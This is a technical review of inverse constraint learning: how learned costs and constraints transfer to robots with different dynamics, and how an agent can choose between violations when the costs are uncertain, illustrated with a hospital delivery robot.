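The theorem is about inferring the reward when the constraints are known, which is the reverse of inverse constraint learning. It still applies to penalties, because a penalty is an unknown part of the demonstrator's reward. If the penalty can take any value for any action, knowing the nominal reward doesn't reduce the ambiguity. Closing a route is then a change in the transition probabilities. The theorem doesn't help with limits in an unavoidable conflict, because no policy meets the limits and so none is optimal under any reward.

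Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a grid of 36 cells, where 10% of moves went astray and two limits restricted time spent in certain cells. They gave the learner the expert's exact behaviour, so a shortage of data can't explain the errors. One set of 20 features passed the rank test, and another with a feature for every cell failed it. The table shows how much value the learned policy lost under the true reward:

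| Learner | Original limits | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, 20 features | about 0 | about 0 |
| Knows the limits, 36 features | about 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, 36 features | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Of the two learners that ignored the limits, the one with 36 features did ten times better than the other in the original setting but twice as badly in the new one. A close fit to the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a reward will transfer. However, this experiment only removed limits, and didn't change the dynamics or force the agent to break a constraint.

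Later work studies which demonstrations remove the ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two experts are enough for transfer to any dynamics if their own dynamics differ sufficiently. With one expert, it guarantees transfer only to local changes in the dynamics. These results don't contradict the 2023 theorem, because they concern how much reward the agent loses, while the theorem requires identical behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a way to choose which dynamics to collect demonstrations in. For the hospital, this suggests recording porters in two very different buildings rather than recording twice as many trips in one.

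### A robot that moves differently

Earlier, a learner wrongly banned a dry ramp because a loaded robot couldn't stop before the wet floor below. Control engineers call the wet floor the *failure set*. Its *backward reachable tube* also includes the ramp and every other state from which failure is inevitable.

Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal constraint learner recovers the tube. A demonstrator who never fails also never enters the tube, since entering it leads to failure. Banning the whole tube therefore produces the same best behaviour as banning only the failure set, and safe demonstrations can't tell the two bans apart. The learner then compares the demonstrator with an agent that has no constraints. If $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are how often the agent and the demonstrator visit a state, the best classifier is

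$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

When choices are noisy, the unconstrained agent visits every state at least occasionally, and the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube. The formula's value is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

Researchers tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. The learner received about 200 demonstrations from experts who knew where the obstacle was. For both cars, the learned region resembled the tube that a standard solver computed, and the less agile car had the larger one. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why learners seem to recover the true constraint in experiments with agile robots.

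In theory, a constraint learned from a very agile robot works on a clumsier one, because it contains little more than the obstacle. A constraint learned from a clumsy robot makes an agile one too cautious, as with the ramp. A clumsy robot is also too cautious when it uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one, because it adds its own safety margin to the one already in the constraint.

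This excess caution can create a conflict where none exists. Suppose a corridor 1.6 meters wide has a hazard on each side, and the old robot needed 1 meter of clearance. Every position was too close to one hazard or the other, so the learner marks the whole corridor forbidden. A new robot that needs only 0.3 meters could drive safely down the middle. But if the other routes close, it will weigh which rule to break.

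The same confusion can distort a penalty. Suppose landing in a puddle costs 5 steps, and the old robot slid off a ramp into it on 30% of trips. A learner might then give the ramp a cost of $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ steps. But for a robot with worn wheels that slides on 90% of trips, the ramp should cost 4.5 steps. It is safer to attach the cost to the puddle and estimate each robot's chance of sliding separately.

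Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from robots with varied dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The overlap should approximate the failure set, but they leave testing this to future work. They also suggest using features that don't depend on the dynamics.

### How bad is the middle of a forbidden region?

When every route enters a forbidden region, the robot must choose between them using the cost function's values inside that region. The ideal classifier above can't distinguish between these routes because it is infinite throughout the region. In their experiment, Qadri and colleagues kept the classifier's output between −1 and 1 and treated anything above 0.6 as forbidden. Yang and Sibai also train towards only two values, and we saw that such scores depend on how often the simulated trips visit each cell.

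FLoRA has a related difficulty because its demonstrations contain only correct driving. Xiong and colleagues add constraints to training so that the learned rules don't accept everything. The method worked well for choosing between plans in simulated traffic, but correct driving can't show which of two serious breaches is worse.

Even real breaches can be too shallow to determine the penalty for deeper ones. The porter cut 0.2 meters into the one-meter gap around the beds, where each meter saved 4 steps. Penalties of $10x^2$ and $33.3x^3$ explain that choice equally well, where $x$ is the distance in meters by which the robot cuts in. But they lead to opposite decisions if the robot must choose between passing a bed with a gap of only 0.2 meters, so that $x = 0.8$, and crossing a quiet cell at a cost of 12 steps. The robot would pass the bed under the first formula, which gives a penalty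 of 6.4 steps, and cross the quiet cell under the second, which gives 17.

Watching the porter at a corner where each meter saves 8 steps would let us tell the two formulas apart, since they predict cuts of 0.40 and 0.28 meters there. We would still be extrapolating to 0.8 meters. To avoid that, we would need demonstrations with deeper breaches or answers to questions about them.

### What the transfer experiments measured

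MESC-IRL has the most directly relevant transfer test, because it moves learned penalties to a new map. Glazier and colleagues first learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one of their grids with unreliable moves. They then generated a grid of the same size with different start and goal positions, coloured cells and constrained cells. Two learners each received 50 demonstrations from the new grid, one starting from the old penalties and the other from scratch. Over 50 repeats, the learner with the old penalties converged faster, earned more reward and matched the new demonstrations more closely.

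Because the learner also received new demonstrations, this experiment tests whether the old penalties are a useful starting point for learning, not whether they would have worked on the new grid unaided. The constrained cells had moved, so penalties attached to particular cells were probably wrong at first, but the new demonstrations could correct them. Glazier and colleagues attribute the higher final reward to using both sets of demonstrations, so part of the advantage may come from having 100 demonstrations instead of 50. A test with no new demonstrations would be more informative. As in their other experiments, all the true penalties were equal, so the test couldn't show whether differences in severity carry over.

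*ILCL* (2025) tests transfer more strictly, using constraints written in temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events. It applies the learned constraints in new, randomly generated environments (10 for one task and 4 for each of two others) and trains a new policy in each. This tests whether the constraints work in new environments, but not whether an agent that has to break one would know which violation is worse.

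The usual benchmarks can't measure whether learned costs carry over to conflicts the demonstrators never faced. Liu and colleagues' benchmark has five simulated robots and a highway simulation built from 3,041 recorded scenarios. The true cost of an action is 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The benchmark scores a policy by its violation rate (the probability that a trip breaks a constraint) and its "feasible reward" (the reward earned before the first violation).

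Liu and colleagues propose a method that learns a distribution over possible constraints, but it still often violated constraints on some of these tests. Its violation rate ranged from 0% on the half-cheetah to 59% on the swimming robot. On the highway, it broke the speed limit on 24% of trips and the distance rule on 31%.

In an unavoidable conflict, though, every policy has a violation rate of 100%. Feasible reward could even be higher for the wrong option, because an agent that earns reward for progress scores higher if it violates a constraint later in the trip. For example, a robot that wakes a patient at the last step would score higher than one that crosses a puddle at the first.

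Two of the benchmark's extra tests provide little evidence on this question. In one, the demonstrations break the constraint on 20%, 50% or 80% of trips, but random actions caused these violations, so they don't show what the demonstrator would accept. The other requires a car to stay below 40 meters per second and at least 20 meters from other vehicles. The learned policies earned much less reward with both rules than with one, while their violation rates barely changed. A driver can usually obey both rules by slowing down, so this test doesn't require a choice between them.

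### What would a conflict test look like?

A limited search found no experiment that trains a learner where violations are avoidable and tests it where they are unavoidable. Parts of this design already exist. PBICRL's experiments used penalties of different sizes, and the driving studies compared pairs of rule-breaking trips. *ConTraIRL* (2026) trains its learner on each type of dynamics and each goal, then tests it on a pairing of the two that it never saw in training. A conflict test could hold out combinations of rules in the same way.

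A test could use four rules with known violation costs, such as 2, 5, 12 and 30 steps. Every training map would have a compliant route, with detours ranging from 1 to 40 steps so that the demonstrator sometimes breaks each rule on purpose. Detour length must be unrelated to a rule's violation cost. If the rules with the highest costs also had the longest detours, a learner that measured only the detour lengths on the training maps would pass.

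Every route on the test maps would break at least one rule, and the learner would get no new demonstrations. Four rules make six pairs, and allowing one to five breaches of each rule in a pair gives 150 conflicts. The two rules in some pairs should never appear together during training. Further rounds could change one thing at a time, such as how slippery the floor is, whether one route breaks two rules, or how deep the breaches are, so that if performance drops, we would know which assumption failed.

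The score should measure whether the learner ranks the options correctly and how much harm its mistakes cause. Here are three sets of learned costs, compared with true costs of 5 steps for a wet cell and 12 for a quiet one. In each conflict, the two routes are equally long:

| Learned costs (wet, quiet) | 1 wet or 1 quiet | 2 wet or 1 quiet | 3 wet or 1 quiet | 5 wet or 2 quiet | Total extra harm |
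|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs: 5, 12 | wet | wet | quiet | quiet | 0 steps |
| 50, 50 | tie | quiet (wrong) | quiet | quiet | 5.5 on average |
| 4.4, 2.2 | quiet (wrong) | quiet (wrong) | quiet | quiet | 9 |
| 5, 16 | wet | wet | wet (wrong) | wet (wrong) | 4 |

The last two learners each get two conflicts right, but the one with costs of 4.4 and 2.2 does more than twice as much harm. With any of these costs, the robot takes the 10-step clear route in the original building, so existing benchmarks would give every row the same reward and a violation rate of zero.

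Nobody knows people's true costs, so a test with people needs another standard for judging the learner. The hospital could record porters' ordinary trips, ask the same porters how they would handle conflicts, and keep those answers out of the training data. Porters will disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, so the learner's accuracy should be compared with how well one porter's answers predict another's.

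Researchers could roughly test this with the Reasonable Crowd data by training on pairs that include a compliant drive and testing on pairs where both drives break a rule. Only about 130 of the 1,682 pairs are likely to include a compliant drive, which is very few for 14 rules.

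## What can an agent do while the costs remain uncertain?

A robot may face a conflict between constraints before anyone has worked out how bad it is to violate each one. It can still choose sensibly if it tracks which costs are possible and how likely each is, instead of relying on a single estimate.

### A distribution instead of one estimate

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, which gives each possible set of costs a probability before any demonstrations. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the demonstrations under those costs, then rescales the result to get the *posterior*. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) applies this to constraints with a method called BICRL.

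As Liu and colleagues describe it, each sample in BICRL consists of a set of constrained states and one multiplier, the penalty for entering any of them. The program calculates how probable the demonstrations are under each combination, so the samples collect around those that make the demonstrations more probable. It can then return either the most probable combination or an average over the samples.

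The average is more informative about places the porter rarely visits. Suppose the learner starts by giving the operating theatres and the quiet ward each a 50% chance of being off limits, and compares each route separately with the 10-step clear route. The theatre route takes 16 steps, so at $\beta = 1$ a porter allowed to use it would still choose the clear route 99.75% of the time. A hundred clear-route trips raise the probability that the theatres are off limits to only 56%. The quiet route takes 8 steps, and five clear-route trips raise the probability that the ward is off limits above 99.99%. The most probable combination has both places off limits, but the averages show that there is hardly any evidence about the theatres.

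Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately and produces safer policies than earlier methods. It also works with partial trajectories and imperfect demonstrators. A hierarchical version saves computation by inferring constraints in parts of the environment and then combining them. Liu and colleagues note that BICRL mainly suits environments with finitely many states, because sampling sets of states from a continuous space is intractable.

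The single multiplier is a problem when rules conflict, because it makes three wet cells worse than one ward cell whatever the porter thinks. A learner can instead sample a separate penalty for each rule, as the later method for ranked groups does, but the estimates then depend heavily on the prior. If the porter's detours show only that the penalty for a ward cell is at least 10 steps, the prior determines how far above 10 the estimate is. With the same evidence, spreading the probability evenly from 10 to 20 gives an average of 15, while spreading it from 10 to 40 gives 25.

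Sampling is also slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still favors it over variational methods, which need less computation but assume a shape for the posterior in advance. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the uncertainty estimates from a variational method were too unreliable for deciding what to ask next.

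### Constraints with a confidence level

Another approach lets the user decide how cautious the learned constraint should be. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CA-ICRL, a method designed to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with a probability the user chooses. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the share of people who would judge trajectory $\tau$ safe. CA-ICRL keeps a Beta distribution over $\phi(\tau)$, whose two parameters work like counts of evidence for and against $\tau$ being safe. A neural network compares $\tau$ with each demonstration and adds a fraction to each count.

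CA-ICRL then uses the value that $\phi(\tau)$ exceeds with the chosen confidence. At 90% confidence and with no counts against, three counts in favor give a value of 56% and thirty give 93%. More demonstrations therefore allow a looser constraint at the same confidence. If the resulting policy still earns less reward than the user needs, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

With the confidence set to 70%, policies violated the true constraint on fewer than 30% of trips on four of five simulated robots. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method did poorly. On a simulated walker, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. These violation rates are limited evidence for the stated confidence, because a constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to a violation on every trip, or on none if the policy never enters the region it wrongly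 allows.

Later work also tries to identify where there is little evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Xu and Liu that penalizes disagreement between variants of the constraint network and adds generated trajectories to the training data. Zhang and colleagues object that this method and CA-ICRL still need to collect data in the environment during training. SafeQIL, by Papadopoulos and Vouros, aims to give actions in undemonstrated states lower values than demonstrated actions, because those states may be unsafe. After the burst pipe, this lowers the value of both remaining routes without showing which is worse.

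### Choosing between two ranges

Suppose again that option X crosses three wet cells, option Y crosses one ward cell, and both take the same number of steps. The porter's trips imply that crossing a wet cell costs between 4 and 9 steps and crossing a ward cell costs at least 10. We assume an upper limit of 20 for the ward cell. X's violations then cost between 12 and 27 steps, and Y's cost between 10 and 20.

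The robot could choose the option with the lowest average cost, the lowest worst case or the smallest possible *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. For the averages, we treat every cost in a range as equally likely and the two costs as independent. The last column raises the upper limit for a ward cell from 20 to 28:

| | X (three wet cells) | Y, limit of 20 | Y, limit of 28 |
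|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 19.5 | 15 | 19 |
| Worst case | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Largest regret | 17 | 8 | 16 |

With a limit of 20, all three methods favor the ward. With a limit of 28, the worst case favors the water, while the average and the regret still favor the ward. The average and the regret agree because, with two options and evenly spread costs, both compare the midpoints of the ranges. They can disagree if very high costs are possible but unlikely. If a ward cell could cost up to 40 steps but averages 16, the average favors the ward, while the regret favors the water because the largest regret is 28 for the ward and 17 for the water.

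The usual argument for using the average is Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 result that planning with the posterior's mean reward minimizes the expected loss, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains. But computing that mean requires probabilities, and nobody at the hospital has measured how likely a ward cost of 28 is. Planning for the worst case requires only the ranges, but it penalizes whichever rule we know least about.

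*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions a compromise, *conditional value-at-risk*, which averages over only the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. With a limit of 28, those cases average 26.3 steps for the water and 27.1 for the ward, so the robot should cross the water. If we average over more than the worst two thirds, the ward becomes the better choice.

### Which question to ask next

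Demonstrations alone can leave out what a robot needs to know. Bıyık (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an aggressive driver, whose behavior is unlike anything it has seen, and has an accident when it copies its demonstrations. A learner that can ask for more information has to decide what to ask.

An agent can request demonstrations where it is most uncertain. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a learner that does this in states where its posterior over rewards is most spread out. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) apply a similar idea to constraints in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. Their program finds the most uncertain point on its estimated boundary of the forbidden region. It then requests a demonstration between a start and a goal chosen so that the shortest safe path should touch the boundary at that point.

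With a simulated vehicle and three obstacle shapes, the program misclassified between 0% and 0.4% of test points, compared with 0.9% to 5.1% when the starts and goals were random. On a simulated quadcopter, the error was 0.8% instead of 5.8%. But these questions are meant to find the boundary. In the hospital, the program would request trips around the edges of the puddle, which wouldn't show whether three wet cells are worse than one ward cell.

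The agent can instead ask the question expected to improve its decision most. With an upper limit of 28, the robot would take the ward route at an average cost of 19. The table shows how much an honest, error-free answer would reduce the cost on average. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Question | Information | Average saving per trip |
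|---|---|---|
| Is a theatre cell worse than some evenly balanced number of steps? | 1 bit | 0 steps |
| Is a wet cell worse than 6.5 steps? | 1 bit | 1.6 steps |
| Is a ward cell worse than 19 steps? | 1 bit | 2.0 steps |
| Are three wet cells worse than one ward cell? | just under 1 bit | 2.5 steps |

In the second row, if a wet cell costs less than 6.5 steps, three of them cost 15.75 steps on average, so the robot switches to the water and saves 3.25 steps. This happens half the time. The direct question provides slightly less information than the others, but it saves the most steps because its answer shows which option is better.

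If the porter never errs, observing more detours doesn't narrow the range of possible costs. If the porter sometimes errs and $\beta = 1$, a hundred detours make a cost of 14, relative to 28, about six times less likely, but a cost of 19 only about 1% less likely. One answer about the conflict itself is then more useful for choosing a route than another hundred detours.

An agent can also decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates a high-confidence bound on how much value the current policy might be losing. The agent can stop when that bound is small enough, even if it is still unsure about costs that wouldn't change its behavior.

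### What efficient exploration guarantees

Yue and colleagues prove bounds on the number of samples needed by two exploration algorithms, which visit states, record what happens there and observe what the expert would do. The first, BEAR, treats the possible error in its cost estimates as a reward, so it explores where that error could be largest. The second, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal. PCSE was more efficient than BEAR and outperformed four standard exploration strategies on the test grids.

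With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a target error of $\varepsilon$, BEAR needs a number of samples that grows roughly as

$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

with further factors for the sizes of the rewards and costs. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples. When the algorithm stops, every cost function that fits the expert has a close match in the estimated set with high probability, and every function in the estimated set is close to one that fits.

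If some of the costs that fit the demonstrations favor the water and others favor the ward, BEAR will find both kinds accurately. It can't learn from the conflict between them, which the theory leaves out.

### Waiting for a person

The robot could stop and ask a nurse which route to take. If the answer is always right, asking is worthwhile when

$$c_{\text{wait}} + \mathbb{E}\big[\min(X, Y)\big] \;<\; \min\big(\mathbb{E}[X],\, \mathbb{E}[Y]\big),$$

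where $X$ and $Y$ are the costs of the two options and $c_{\text{wait}}$ is the cost of waiting. With an upper limit of 28, the left side is $c_{\text{wait}} + 16.5$ and the right side is 19, so the robot should wait only if waiting costs less than 2.5 steps. At two seconds per step, the nurse has five seconds to answer.

If the pipe stays broken for 200 deliveries, the same answer is worth about 500 steps, so the robot may do better by taking the ward route now and getting an answer for later trips. Better still, the hospital could ask porters about likely conflicts before a pipe bursts.

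Waiting can also break a rule. The medicine may be due at a fixed time, or the robot may be blocking a fire exit. Deferring is then a third option with its own violation cost, and a robot that ignores this cost will wait too often. The robot also needs a fallback in case nobody answers.

### When caution leads to freezing

The idea of planning cautiously because the objective is uncertain goes back to *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues. They treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, but doesn't think of lava. Because there was no lava in training, the written reward contains almost no information about how bad lava is, just as the hospital's step count contains none about wet floors. A planner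 that guards against the bad possibilities therefore goes around the lava.

Qadri and colleagues compare this problem of reward design with the difficulty of specifying constraints, such as which terrain would flip an off-road vehicle. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) also deals with situations the demonstrations leave out, using a prior over the cost of exploring unobserved states. But its method maximizes the expected result rather than the worst-case result, so a robot can investigate unfamiliar situations instead of just avoiding them. For example, a fruit-picking robot should turn a fruit around to check whether it is ripe, even if no demonstrator did.

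One objection to worst-case planning is that the agent may do nothing when every option looks bad. Suppose the upper limit for a ward cell is again 20, and not delivering the medicine costs 19 steps. The worst case is 27 for the water, 20 for the ward and 19 for staying put, so the robot stays put even though the ward route costs only 15 on average. If it chooses by regret instead, it takes the ward route, which has a largest regret of 8, compared with 9 for staying put. Choosing by regret doesn't always prevent inaction, because if staying put cost 17, its largest regret would be 7 and the robot would still stay put.

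Freezing is reasonable if staying put does little harm. But if nobody has given staying put a cost, a planner counts it as zero and the robot never delivers the medicine. Even with a realistic cost for staying put, worst-case planning needs upper limits on the costs of the other options, and a log of perfect compliance provides none. Somebody has to assume these limits, and raising the ward's limit from 26 to 28 is enough to send the robot through the water instead of the ward. Neither limit is needed if a porter can be asked to compare the two routes directly.
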